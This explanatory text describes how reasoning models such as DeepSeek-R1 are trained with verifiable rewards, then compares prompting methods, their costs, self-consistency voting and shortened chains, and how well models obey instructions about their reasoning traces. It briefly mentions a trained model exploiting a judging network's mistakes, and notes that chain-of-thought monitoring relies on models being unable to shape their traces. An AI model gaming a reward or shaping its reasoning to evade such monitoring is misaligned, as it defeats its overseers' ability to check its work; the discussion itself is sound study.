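The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides a base model's further training into instruction tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last method is the newest, and it rewards the model when a program confirms its final answer.

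The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full account of the method in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The company first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, using reinforcement learning alone.

#### One problem, step by step

Suppose the training set asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but six numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. A solver who forgets the overlap gets 53. Training on this problem would go as follows:

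1. A program puts the question into a fixed template. The template describes an assistant that first reasons and then answers, with a pair of markers around each part. It contains no solved problem.
2. The model writes 16 outputs. Its temperature is 1, so they differ. Suppose that four of them reach 47 and twelve reach 53.
3. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It adds an equally weighted reward for using the markers correctly. Nothing in the reward depends on the quality of the reasoning.
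4. The program compares each output with the rest of the group. It calculates an advantage, A = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation. If all 16 outputs use the markers correctly, that part of the reward cancels out. The four correct outputs then get an advantage of about +1.7 and the twelve wrong ones about −0.6.
5. The training software adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in the four correct outputs more likely and those in the twelve wrong ones less likely.

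The adjustment in the last step tries to increase this quantity, averaged over the outputs:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

Here ρ is the output's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes the incentive to change the model too much based on one batch. KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β, which was only 0.001 for R1-Zero, sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

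If all 16 outputs are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Useful problems are therefore ones the model solves only some of the time. Their answers must also be easy to check reliably. Guo and colleagues avoided using another neural network to judge the reasoning, because a model trained this way can learn to exploit the judging network's mistakes.

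Each training step used 16 outputs for each of 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million outputs. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Self-consistency raised it to 86.7%.

#### Why long chains appear without an exemplar

The outputs grew longer throughout training, although nobody showed the model a long solution and the reward did not depend on length. The step-by-step procedure suggests how this can happen. If a correct output contains the line "15 is a multiple of both, so I have counted it twice", the update makes that line more likely, along with the general habit of checking a count. If outputs with checks are right more often than outputs without them, training makes checking more common and the outputs longer. Partway through training,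 R1-Zero began to use the word "wait" much more often when rechecking its work.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen checks that the model already produces by chance. DeepSeek's preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains that the base model's training data included much mathematics and code, as well as some web pages containing answers generated by OpenAI's models. The base model had therefore been trained on many chains of thought, and reinforcement learning selected from what it could already write. The prompt template also included an instruction to reason before answering, so the process began from something close to zero-shot CoT.

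Guo and colleagues skipped the usual training on human-written solutions at this stage because they suspected it would limit what the model explored. Such solutions tend to leave out false starts and checking. When they doubled the output limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in training, accuracy and response length both jumped, so the old limit had probably been cutting some solutions short.

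Because training rewards the whole output, it also reinforces anything else that successful outputs happen to contain, including unnecessary checks. This may partly explain why reasoning models often use too many tokens on easy questions, a fault that Guo and colleagues acknowledge in their own model.

#### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers first trained the base model on thousands of readable, conversational chains. They then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language, though this reward lowered performance slightly. Next they had the model generate many solutions and trained on the best ones along with other kinds of text, about 800,000 samples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A final round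 of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

The AIME score fell from R1-Zero's 77.9% to 59.0% after the first round of training on readable chains. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished model scored 79.8%. DeepSeek also trained smaller open models to imitate R1's outputs, a process called distillation.

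After this training, the model tends to write a long chain of thought whether or not the prompt asks for one. An exemplar with only four lines of working may even lead the model to reason more briefly and less carefully than it was rewarded for doing in training.

### Exemplars on reasoning models

Guo and colleagues report that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" DeepSeek-R1's performance. They recommend describing the problem directly and specifying the answer format, without examples. They give no scores for this finding in the article, so the size of the loss is unclear.

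*From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) came to a similar conclusion after testing OpenAI's o1-preview on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. With no examples, o1-preview scored 96.0%, whereas GPT-4 Turbo had needed selected examples, written steps and repeated voting to reach 90.2%. Adding five examples to o1-preview's prompt lowered its accuracy significantly over three runs. On other medical tests, examples generally made no difference or lowered accuracy somewhat.

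The template introduces the examples as questions "with answers" and apparently has no place for reasoning steps. The result is therefore better evidence about answer-only examples than about few-shot CoT. Scores near 96% also leave little room for any prompt to help, especially since some MedQA questions have faulty answer keys.

Two other techniques worked better. Taking the most common answer from several runs, with the options in a different order each time, raised accuracy on every test. The second technique was to tell the model to take as much time as it needed. It produced many more reasoning tokens than a prompt that claimed an emergency and asked for the quickest possible answer, and accuracy tended to be higher.

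#### A result on the other side

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, found large gains from both zero-shot and few-shot CoT. They tested seven open reasoning models, five of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on six sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy improved in 72% of the comparisons. The largest distilled model, with 32 billion parameters, scored as follows, in percent:

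| Prompt | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 82.7 | 42.3 | 10.0 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 92.0 | 75.6 | 13.3 |
| Five exemplars | 83.2 | 79.0 | 43.3 |

On AIME, a single exemplar did even better, at 56.7%. Ge and colleagues attribute the gains to less overthinking. The model averaged 414 reflections per AIME problem, counted by phrases such as "Wait", when given the question alone, and fewer than three when given five exemplars.

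The weak point is the baseline, because a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 should solve far more than 10% of AIME problems. In the same study, the 8-billion-parameter version solved 36.7% when given only the question. The 32-billion-parameter model probably failed for reasons that had little to do with its ability to reason. Its hundreds of reflections on one problem suggest that it was stuck in a loop. Ge and colleagues set the temperature to zero, whereas DeepSeek recommends 0.5 to 0.7 for these models to prevent endless repetition.

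They also used a plain "Question:" and "Answer:" layout. With the question alone, many outputs on MATH contained fewer than 30 tokens of thinking, so the model was sometimes answering almost directly. According to DeepSeek's notes for a later version of R1, earlier versions needed a marker at the start of the output to force them to think. An instruction or an exemplar could easily have helped a model that was looping or skipping its reasoning without helping one that was working normally.

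The data also don't fit the idea that fewer reflections caused the gains. Zero-shot CoT cut reflections from 414 to about eight, yet the model solved only one more AIME problem out of 30. On the 8-billion-parameter model, exemplars lowered the AIME score from 36.7% to 23.3%, and the instruction lowered it to 3.3%.

The claim that one exemplar is best needs more evidence. The gap between one exemplar and five on AIME is four problems, and the scores for two, three and four exemplars went down and then up again. Ge and colleagues do show that exemplars can strongly change how these models reason. When the prompt included short exemplars, correct solutions on MATH clustered around 100 tokens, so the models had copied the exemplars' length. If a distilled model loops, the user should correct the temperature and layout first, and can then try one short exemplar.

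#### Results from 2026

Newer work suggests that the value of examples depends on whether they contain something the model hasn't already learned. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) found that proprietary models gained less from examples than open ones. Its explanation is that better-trained models have less to learn from examples, which is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' results.

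*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) used an artificial task that could not have appeared in exactly that form in any model's training data. The names of fruits stand for points on a small graph, and the prompt contains a random walk between them. The model has to work out the layout from the prompt and name the fruit two steps to the right. With 32 examples, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy, and stronger models generally gained a lot from the examples. Accuracy was clearly lower when the researchers shuffled the walk in the question, so the models were doing more than ruling out unlikely fruits.

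The examples in that test had no written steps, and the researchers turned the models' reasoning off or down. The result shows that strong models still learn from examples when a task has its own rule, but it doesn't support few-shot CoT. Grade-school arithmetic has no such rule, which may be why examples help so little with it.

A prompt can also include dozens or hundreds of exemplars with steps. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that this helped mainly reasoning models and gave unstable results with other models on reasoning tasks. Choosing exemplars by their similarity to the question failed on these tasks, because similar-looking questions can need different procedures. The order of the exemplars also mattered more as their number grew. The benefit to reasoning models conflicts with DeepSeek's blanket warning about few-shot prompts, although a few exemplars may well have different effects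 from a few hundred.

### What developers advise

Developers' advice appears to conflict. According to Nori and colleagues, OpenAI's guide to o1 advised against asking the model to think step by step and warned that too much added context could hurt performance. DeepSeek's instructions for R1 recommend that prompts for mathematics include the common sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer.

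The second half of DeepSeek's sentence is useful because it tells the model where to put the answer so that a scoring program can find it. The first half, which asks the model to reason, is probably harmless and may have helped early versions that sometimes skipped their reasoning. DeepSeek does not advise adding exemplars. Meincke and colleagues measured the effect of the instruction to reason on reasoning models and found that it improved accuracy little relative to the time it added.

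Such advice also goes out of date quickly. DeepSeek originally told R1 users to avoid a system prompt (a separate block of standing instructions) and to put everything in the user's message. It later said that the May 2025 version worked with system prompts and no longer had to be forced to begin thinking. Users should therefore read the notes for the exact version they run, and readers of an older experiment should check whether it followed the notes available at the time.

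### What the prompt still sets

A prompt for a reasoning model can leave the method to the model and concentrate on what the model has no way of knowing. For a shared restaurant bill, it might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Split the bill below among four people. Dana had no wine. |
| Constraints | Take off the 10% discount before adding the 8% tax. Round each share to the nearest cent, and make the shares add up to the total. |
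| Answer format | One line per person: the name, a comma, the amount. No explanation. |
| Reasoning effort | Chosen in the software's settings, outside the text |

The constraints matter most here because several ways of splitting the bill are reasonable, and the model cannot work out by reasoning which one the user wants. On the medical tests, o1-preview scored slightly higher when the prompt described the task more fully. Those prompts also told the model to think deeply, however, so the description may not account for the whole gain.

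A strict answer format does little harm to a reasoning model's performance, because the model can work through the problem in its trace before it writes the answer. An instruction-tuned model told "No explanation" has to answer directly and may do much worse. Reasoning models often fail to follow instructions about the trace itself.

One or two examples of finished answers may work better than a paragraph of rules for conveying a format that is hard to describe or a private convention, such as how a company sorts its complaints. Nori and colleagues' results are a reason to compare accuracy with and without the examples before adopting them. Examples with full written steps are worth trying when the task needs a particular procedure that the model keeps getting wrong.

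The reasoning-effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Users choose a level such as "none" or "low" when they send the prompt, which is a more direct control than claiming an emergency in the prompt itself. The levels are not always equivalent across models. In the graph experiment, the researchers set GPT-6.1-Terra and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus to "none" but Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash to "low", so Gemini may still have reasoned a little.

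A comparison of two prompts should keep the reasoning level fixed, and a report of the results should state that level, the model's version and the limit on output length. For everyday use, a sample of real questions is worth running at both a low and a higher level. If the same questions fail at both, the prompt is more likely to be missing a fact or a constraint than to need more reasoning.

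## What each method costs and how reliable it is

AI developers charge by the token, and a token the model writes costs several times as much as one it reads. The price of a prompting method therefore depends mainly on how much it makes the model write. A single trace from a reasoning model can cost more than a hundred direct answers, so it is worth paying for only if it prevents errors that matter.

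### The price of one question

For one call to a model, the cost is:

cost = input price × (instruction + exemplars + question) + output price × (steps + answer)

The table below shows example costs for a 100-token question, assuming an output token costs five times as much as an input token. One unit is the price of one input token, and the numbers in brackets are token counts.

| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost in units |
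|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 100 | 5 | 125 |
| Zero-shot CoT in one call, with a 6-token instruction | 106 | 150 | 856 |
| Few-shot CoT with eight 100-token exemplars | 900 | 100 | 1,400 |
| The same, with the exemplars cached at a tenth of the price | 900 | 100 | 680 |
| Reasoning model | 100 | 3,000 | 15,100 |

The price ratio matches current price lists. Anthropic's documentation page *Prompt caching* lists output at five times the price of input for every current Claude model, from Haiku 5.5 ($0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens) to Fable 5.2 ($8 and $40). OpenAI uses the same ratio for its GPT-6 models. Google's ratio ranges from five for Gemini 3.7 Flash to about eight for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and its output price also covers the tokens in the reasoning trace.

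Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol both cost $2 per million input tokens. At that price, 1,000 questions would cost 25 cents with direct answers, $1.71 with zero-shot CoT, $2.80 with uncached exemplars and $30.20 with a reasoning model. The choice of model can affect cost more than the choice of method. At Anthropic's prices, a 3,000-token trace from Haiku 5.5 costs less than a quarter as much as a 150-token chain from Fable 5.2.

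The output lengths are invented, and those for the ordinary chains are probably a little low. In the tests for *Chain of Draft* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o averaged 278 output tokens on GSM8K with zero-shot CoT and 205 with exemplars. The 3,000 tokens for a reasoning model are realistic for competition mathematics, since Qwen3 32B averaged about 4,400 on MATH-500 in the tests for *Focused Chain-of-Thought*.

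Exemplars can offset part of their cost by making the model write less. In the table, they save 50 output tokens, or 250 units. That covers 250 exemplar tokens at full price, or 2,500 at a tenth of that price, which is why the cached few-shot prompt is cheaper than zero-shot CoT.

#### A second call for the answer

With the two-call version of zero-shot CoT, the user also pays for the model to reread the first prompt and the chain. If the lead-in has 10 tokens and the model replies with five, the second call costs (106 + 150 + 10) + 5 × 5, or 291 units. The total rises by a third, to 1,147, and the user waits for two replies. Asking for a boxed answer in the first call avoids the second call.

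#### Caching the exemplars

Prompt caching stores the internal values a model calculates while reading the beginning of a prompt. If the next prompt begins with exactly the same tokens, the service reuses them and charges less for that part.

The exemplars therefore have to come first and the new question last. A date or a user's name at the top of the prompt prevents a match, and so does choosing different exemplars for each question.

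Anthropic and OpenAI charge 1.25 times the input price to store text for their shortest period, five minutes at Anthropic and 30 at OpenAI. Reading it back costs a tenth of the input price on most models and less on several of the newest. With reading priced at a tenth, the first few-shot question in the example costs 1,600 units and each later one costs 680, for an average of 772 over ten questions.

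Short prompts don't qualify. The minimum is 512 tokens on Anthropic's newest models and 1,024 on OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 onwards, so 800 tokens of exemplars are long enough for the first company but not the second. OpenAI gives a formula for deciding whether to lengthen a prompt to reach the minimum. Over N requests, it's cheaper to extend L tokens of reusable text to the minimum M if

L > M × (r + (w − r) ÷ N)

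where r and w are the prices of reading and storing, as multiples of the input price. With r = 0.1 and w = 1.25, the threshold is about 220 tokens for ten requests and 691 for two. Someone with 800 tokens of exemplars should therefore add a few more, even for only two questions.

Experimenters often send all their test questions at once, which can prevent them from benefiting from the cache. At Anthropic, cached text becomes available only when the first response starts, so it's better to send one question and wait for its reply to begin before sending the rest. Tests that don't need immediate answers can also use batch processing. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists a 50% discount for this, which can be combined with the caching discount.

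#### Waiting time

Reasoning steps add much more delay than exemplars because the model has to write them one token at a time. In tests by Xu and colleagues, with exemplars in both prompts, GPT-4o took 0.6 seconds to answer directly and 4.2 seconds with a 205-token chain. The extra 3.6 seconds works out at about 57 tokens a second, and at that speed a 3,000-token trace would take nearly a minute.

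Caching shortens the wait before the first token but doesn't make the model generate text faster. Some developers charge extra for more speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, for example, lists a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price.

### When a more expensive method pays

Suppose a method costs C per question and has accuracy a, and each wrong answer costs the user E. The expected total per question is C + E × (1 − a). Comparing this total for a cheap method (1) and an expensive one (2) shows that the expensive method pays when

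E × (a₂ − a₁) > C₂ − C₁

In words, the cost of an error times the gain in accuracy has to exceed the extra cost. The early GSM8K results for text-davinci-002 give accuracies of 10.4% for direct answering, 40.7% for zero-shot CoT and 48.7% with eight exemplars. Combined with the illustrative costs, they lead to these thresholds:

| Change of method | Extra cost (units) | Gain (points) | Pays if an error costs more than |
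|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering to zero-shot CoT | 731 | 30.3 | 2,413 units |
| Zero-shot CoT to eight exemplars | 544 | 8.0 | 6,800 units |
| Zero-shot CoT to eight cached exemplars | −176 | 8.0 | Nothing: it is cheaper and more accurate |

At $2 per million input tokens, the first threshold is about half a cent and the second about 1.4 cents. Without caching, zero-shot CoT is the best choice only between those two thresholds. If it needs a second call, that range disappears, because the call adds enough cost that one of the other two methods is always better.

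These thresholds combine accuracies from 2022 with prices from 2026, so they illustrate the rule but aren't a guide to current models. For GPT-4o, Xu and colleagues measured 94.8% accuracy with zero-shot CoT and 95.4% with exemplars. The difference is about eight of the 1,319 test questions, which could easily be chance. The exemplars also shortened the output. At the measured output lengths, few-shot CoT with 800 tokens of cached exemplars would cost about 1,205 units, compared with 1,498 for zero-shot CoT. On a model like this, saving money may be a better reason to use exemplars than improving accuracy.

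Most errors in real work cost more than a cent or two. If an employee paid $30 an hour needs a minute to correct a wrong answer, the error costs 50 cents, or 250,000 units. In that case, a reasoning model that costs 15,100 units is worth the extra money if it is at least 5.7 points more accurate than zero-shot CoT. An error that nobody notices may cost far more than a minute's work. If users have to wait for the answer, C should also include the value of their time.

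### Getting a question right every time

The decision rule uses average accuracy, which can rise while a model becomes less reliable on questions it used to get right. Meincke and colleagues designed their 2025 study to detect this. They asked eight models the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, 25 times each, with three prompts. One asked for the answer without explanation or thinking, another added "Think step by step", and the third was the question alone, with no required format.

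They reported the average score and the share of questions that a model got right in at least 51%, at least 90% and all of its tries. The table gives the change in percentage points between the prompt for a direct answer and the one for steps:

| Model | Average score | Questions right on all 25 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +13.5 | Significant fall |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11.7 | +10.1 |
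| GPT-4o | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | No significant change |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | −17.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +4.4 (not significant) | Significant fall |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | +3.1 | No significant change |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | +2.9 | No significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | −3.3 | −13.1 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash gained the most on average, but the number of questions it always got right fell. Gemini 1.5 Pro's 17.2-point drop equals 34 of the 198 questions.

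Both changes can happen at once because the two measures are sensitive to changes on different questions. Suppose reasoning steps raise a model's success rate on a hard question from 20% to 60%. The average goes up, but the model will still almost never get that question right 25 times in a row. Suppose they also lower its success rate on an easy question from 100% to 99%. The average hardly moves, but the chance of 25 right answers in a row drops to 78%. Meincke and colleagues likewise attribute the falls to occasional errors on questions the models would otherwise answer correctly.

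As in the earlier ChatGPT tests, most models wrote some steps when given the question alone, so adding the instruction changed much less. For users of these models, forbidding an explanation does more harm than forgetting to ask for one.

Asking for steps made the non-reasoning models take 5 to 15 seconds (35% to 600%) longer than answering directly. The reasoning models took 10 to 20 seconds (20% to 80%) longer. They presumably reasoned before answering under either prompt, so the instruction mostly added to work they were already doing.

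Meincke and colleagues conclude that the gains for reasoning models rarely justify the extra time. The decision rule mostly supports this conclusion. If cost rises in line with time, the instruction adds about 3,000 to 12,000 units to a 15,100-unit answer. A three-point gain is then worth the cost only if an error costs more than about 100,000 to 400,000 units, or 20 to 80 cents at $2 per million input tokens. Many professional errors cost more than that, but a user would first need evidence of a gain on their own task, since Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with the instruction.

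All of this comes from one set of very hard multiple-choice questions, and newer models have since replaced most of the eight.

### Taking a vote

If a model's answers vary from try to try, self-consistency is one remedy. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. It works as follows:

1. Write a chain-of-thought prompt, with or without exemplars.
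2. Sample m chains from the model at a temperature above zero, so that they differ. Wang and colleagues used 0.7 for their two strongest models.
3. Extract the final answer aᵢ from each chain.
4. Return the answer a with the largest count, Σ 1(aᵢ = a), where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if chain i ended in a and 0 if it didn't.

The vote ignores the reasoning once it has produced an answer. On GSM8K, it raised the accuracy of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM as follows, in percent:

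| Prompt | One chain | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CoT | 43.0 | 70.1 |
| Few-shot CoT, eight exemplars | 56.9 | 74.4 |

Kojima and colleagues report the zero-shot figures, and Wang and colleagues, who sampled 40 chains per question, report the 74.4%. Voting cut the exemplars' advantage from 13.9 points to 4.3, so someone who can draw many samples has less need to write exemplars. Voting helped a weak model much less, raising UL2, which has 20 billion parameters, from 4.1% to 7.3%.

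Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each chain's vote by the probability the model assigned to it. This scored 74.1%, no better than a plain vote, because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions. Agreement between chains was a better sign of a correct answer than the probability of any one chain.

#### When the errors agree

Voting works because sound chains reach the same answer, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time. The right answer still wins a large enough vote if each wrong answer is less common than the right one.

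The method fails when most chains make the same error. Twelve of the 16 outputs in the earlier example about multiples of 3 and 5 counted the overlap twice, so a vote would return 53 instead of 47. Sampling more chains would make the vote even more likely to return 53.

Suppose that a question has just one tempting wrong answer, and that the chains are independent. The chance that the vote is right, in percent, is then:

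| Number of chains | Each chain is right 60% of the time | Each chain is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 5 | 68 | 32 |
| 11 | 75 | 25 |
| 41 | 90 | 10 |

A test with equal numbers of these two kinds of question would show no benefit from voting. The risk is greatest for yes-or-no questions, because each has only one possible wrong answer. Arithmetic problems have many, which may partly explain why voting helped so much on GSM8K.

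The table also shows that extra chains become less useful. In the middle column, the first ten extra chains add 15 points, and the next 30 add another 15. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) treats the vote as an estimate of how probable each answer is for the model. As the number of chains grows, the winner is almost always the model's most probable answer. Further chains then rarely change the result, and accuracy levels off at the share of questions on which that answer is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the point of diminishing returns at about 40 chains.

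#### What a vote costs

Forty few-shot chains with cached exemplars cost 27,200 units, nearly twice as much as the reasoning model in the first table. With PaLM's gain of 17.5 points, the chains are worth their cost if an error costs more than about 150,000 units, or 30 cents at the price used earlier. The chains can run in parallel, so the user doesn't wait 40 times as long.

A smaller vote can be good value when a model needs to be right many times in a row. If the model gets a question right on 90% of tries and the chains are independent, a vote of five chains is right at least 99.1% of the time. This raises the chance of 25 right answers in a row from about 7% to about 81%, at five times the cost.

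Voting works only if a program can compare the answers, and the program must count 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. Wang and colleagues restrict the method to questions with a fixed set of answers, though they suggest extending it to free text given a good way to judge whether two texts agree. A close vote is a sign that a person should check the question. Even a unanimous answer can be wrong, because every chain may have made the same mistake.

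### Shorter chains

The reasoning steps account for most of the cost of a chain-of-thought prompt, and many of the words in them aren't part of the calculation. Chain of Draft, a method from Xu and colleagues, asks the model to think step by step but keep each step to a draft of at most five words. The solutions in its exemplars are also written as drafts. One problem asks how many lollipops Jason gave Denny if he started with 20 and has 12 left. An ordinary chain restated the story and took six numbered steps to reach the answer, while the draft is "20 − x = 12; x = 20 − 12 = 8".

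Xu and colleagues' results on GSM8K were:

| Model and prompt | Ordinary chain: accuracy (%) | Tokens | Draft: accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, exemplars | 95.4 | 205 | 91.1 | 44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, exemplars | 95.8 | 190 | 91.4 | 40 |
| GPT-4o, instruction alone | 94.8 | 278 | 84.4 | 76 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instruction alone | 90.4 | 249 | 65.5 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model | 59.1 | 236 | 43.1 | 41 |

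With exemplars, drafts used nearly 80% fewer output tokens but lowered accuracy by a little over four points. GPT-4o's error rate almost doubled, from 4.6% to 8.9%. By the decision rule, saving 161 output tokens is worthwhile only if an error costs less than about 18,700 units, or just under four cents at $2 per million input tokens.

Drafts were a poor choice without exemplars. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 3.6 points higher with them than when it answered directly. Xu and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few solutions in this style, which would also explain the losses on small models.

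Chain of Draft is best known for using as little as 7.6% of the usual tokens. That figure comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions about sport, where its ordinary chains averaged 189 tokens. GPT-4o's ordinary chains averaged only 29 tokens on the same questions, and drafts roughly halved them, so the saving depends on how long the model's ordinary chains are. Both models were more accurate with drafts on this task, so short steps don't always reduce accuracy.

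*Efficient Reasoning via Chain of Unconscious Thought* (2025) objects that a model may make up for shorter steps by writing more of them. Xu and colleagues counted tokens across the whole output and still found savings, so any extra steps didn't cancel the savings in their tests. Extra steps could still do so on harder problems, where five words may be too few for a step.

#### Token budgets

A token budget limits the whole chain and lets the model decide how long each step is. A single fixed budget works poorly for a mix of easy and hard questions, and Xu and colleagues point out that models often far exceed a budget that is unrealistically small. Token-Budget-Aware Reasoning, a 2024 method, estimates a suitable budget for each question. According to the survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), this cuts token use on mathematics tasks by about two-thirds, with small losses of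 accuracy.

Estimating the budget takes an extra call, which might cost 150 units for a 100-token question. Cutting two-thirds of a 150-token chain saves 500 units, so the method would save money in this example, though the user waits for two calls. It would lose money on a question that needs only a 40-token chain.

#### Shortening the trace of a reasoning model

Reasoning models have the most tokens to save. *Focused Chain-of-Thought* shortens their reasoning traces by changing the question rather than asking the model to be brief. A first call extracts the relevant facts into a numbered list, and a second call gives the model only that list and what it has to find. For example, a problem about Eve's shopping is reduced to the price of an apple, the price of a pear and the total to work out.

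On MATH-500, lists written by GPT-5 mini cut Qwen3 32B's output from about 4,400 tokens to 2,300. The lists averaged 126 tokens, far fewer than they saved. On SVAMP, a set of easy word problems, the Qwen3 models used about a third of their usual tokens with the lists. Plan-and-solve prompting had helped text-davinci-003, but it did not noticeably change the accuracy or output length of these reasoning models.

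The reported accuracy was about the same with and without the lists, except for a slight loss on the smallest model. But the measure was Pass@5, which counts a problem as solved if any of five outputs is right. A model whose accuracy on a single answer fell from 90% to 60% would still pass 99% of the time, so the test could miss a large drop. Anyone who plans to use one answer per question should measure single-answer accuracy directly. Hiding the original question is also risky, because the model can't recover a fact that the first call left out.

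For many reasoning models, a lower effort setting is a simpler way to shorten the trace, and it needs no second call.

### The methods compared

The costs below use the same illustrative prices and lengths as before. The one-shot row assumes 100 output tokens. The draft row assumes exemplars of unchanged length and a fifth of the usual output, which is roughly what GPT-4o needed. The accuracies are Xu and colleagues' results for GPT-4o on GSM8K. They will be different for newer models or harder questions.

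| Method | Cost (units) | GPT-4o accuracy (%) | Main weakness | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 125 | 56.9 | Fails when the answer needs a long calculation | Lookups and simple classification |
| Zero-shot CoT | 856 | 94.8 | The form and length of the steps vary | New tasks, or tasks with no exemplars |
| One-shot CoT | 700 | Not tested | The model may copy accidental features of the exemplar | Fixed layouts and single routines |
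| Few-shot CoT, eight exemplars | 1,400, or 680 cached | 95.4 | Exemplars take work to write and may contain misleading patterns | Large numbers of similar questions |
| Drafts with eight exemplars | 1,000, or 280 cached | 91.1 | More errors, above all on small models | Cheap errors and tight time limits |
| Self-consistency, five zero-shot chains | 4,280 | Not tested | Returns the wrong answer when most chains share an error | Short answers that must be right every time |
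| Reasoning model | 15,100 | Does not apply | Long waits, and high cost even on some easy questions | Hard problems where errors are expensive |

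## Why prompts do not fully govern the reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning

A reasoning model's trace accounts for most of its cost, so users may ask for a shorter one to save money. The model may solve the problem without following the request. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) told DeepSeek-R1 to reason in fewer than five words and asked it for the sum of 10 and 5. The trace opened by noting that the user wanted it under five words, a remark that already exceeded the limit, and then continued. The model correctly answered 15.

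This hardly matters to someone who only wants the sum, but it can ruin an experiment that needs traces of a set length, language, format or content. Suppose an experimenter tests whether reasoning in French lowers accuracy by adding "reason only in French" to half of the prompts. If the model reasons in English every time, the two halves will score about the same, and an experimenter who doesn't read the traces may conclude that the language makes no difference.

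CoT controllability is the share of cases in which a model follows an instruction about the form or content of its chain of thought. Low controllability is good for people who monitor models by reading their chains of thought, because a model that can't control what it writes there is more likely to leave an informative record.

### The same rule in the trace and in the answer

ReasonIF contains 300 prompts, each of which combines a question with a rule for the trace. The questions come from GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, two mathematics contests (AMC and AIME) and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. There are six kinds of rule:

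| Rule | Number of prompts |
|---|---|
| Use only one named language, chosen from seven that include English | 52 |
| Stay under a word limit | 53 |
| End with a fixed sentence, such as a notice that AI produced the reasoning | 49 |
| Put everything in JSON, a format for structured data | 47 |
| Write in English, in capitals only | 43 |
| Use no commas | 56 |

Kwon and colleagues tested six open models with 14 to 671 billion parameters. They left out closed models such as Claude because, in October 2025, the companies did not give users the reasoning traces. A program marked each trace as either obeying or breaking the rule.

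Each model also answered the same questions with a prompt that asked it to write out its reasoning in the answer and follow the rule there. On average, the models obeyed the rule in 57.3% of answers but only 15.6% of traces. Qwen3-235B had the highest rate in answers, at 78.7%, but its rate in traces was 25.0%.

None of the six models wrote a reasoning trace in JSON or in capitals. Yet GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote its answer in JSON 75% of the time, so it could follow the rule for answers.

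The comparison between traces and answers is a little unfair, because in the trace the model has to solve the problem and follow the rule at the same time. By the time it writes its answer, it has usually solved the problem and only has to restate the solution in the required form.

### Obeying by accident

Some of the 15.6% is accidental. For each set of questions, Kwon and colleagues set the word limit at the 20th percentile of the lengths of traces produced without any instruction, so a fifth of ordinary traces are already shorter than the limit. A model that meets the limit 20% of the time may therefore be ignoring it.

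That reading strictly fits only one of the six models. According to the paper's appendix, all the limits came from the traces of GPT-OSS-120B, which were usually the shortest. A wordier model that ignored the limit would score below 20%, so a score of 20% from such a model would suggest that the instruction had some effect.

Models can also pass the language rule by accident. Of its 52 prompts, 14 asked for English, so a model that always reasons in English would pass 27% of the 52. All six models scored higher than that, but the weakest scores may be little evidence that a model followed the instruction. DeepSeek-R1 clearly did follow it, since it used the requested language every time.

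Together, these two rules would let a model that always reasons in English, at GPT-OSS-120B's usual length, pass about 25 of the 300 prompts, or 8%. A wordier model would pass closer to 5%. Between a third and a half of the average compliance in traces could therefore be accidental.

### Harder questions, second tries and extra training

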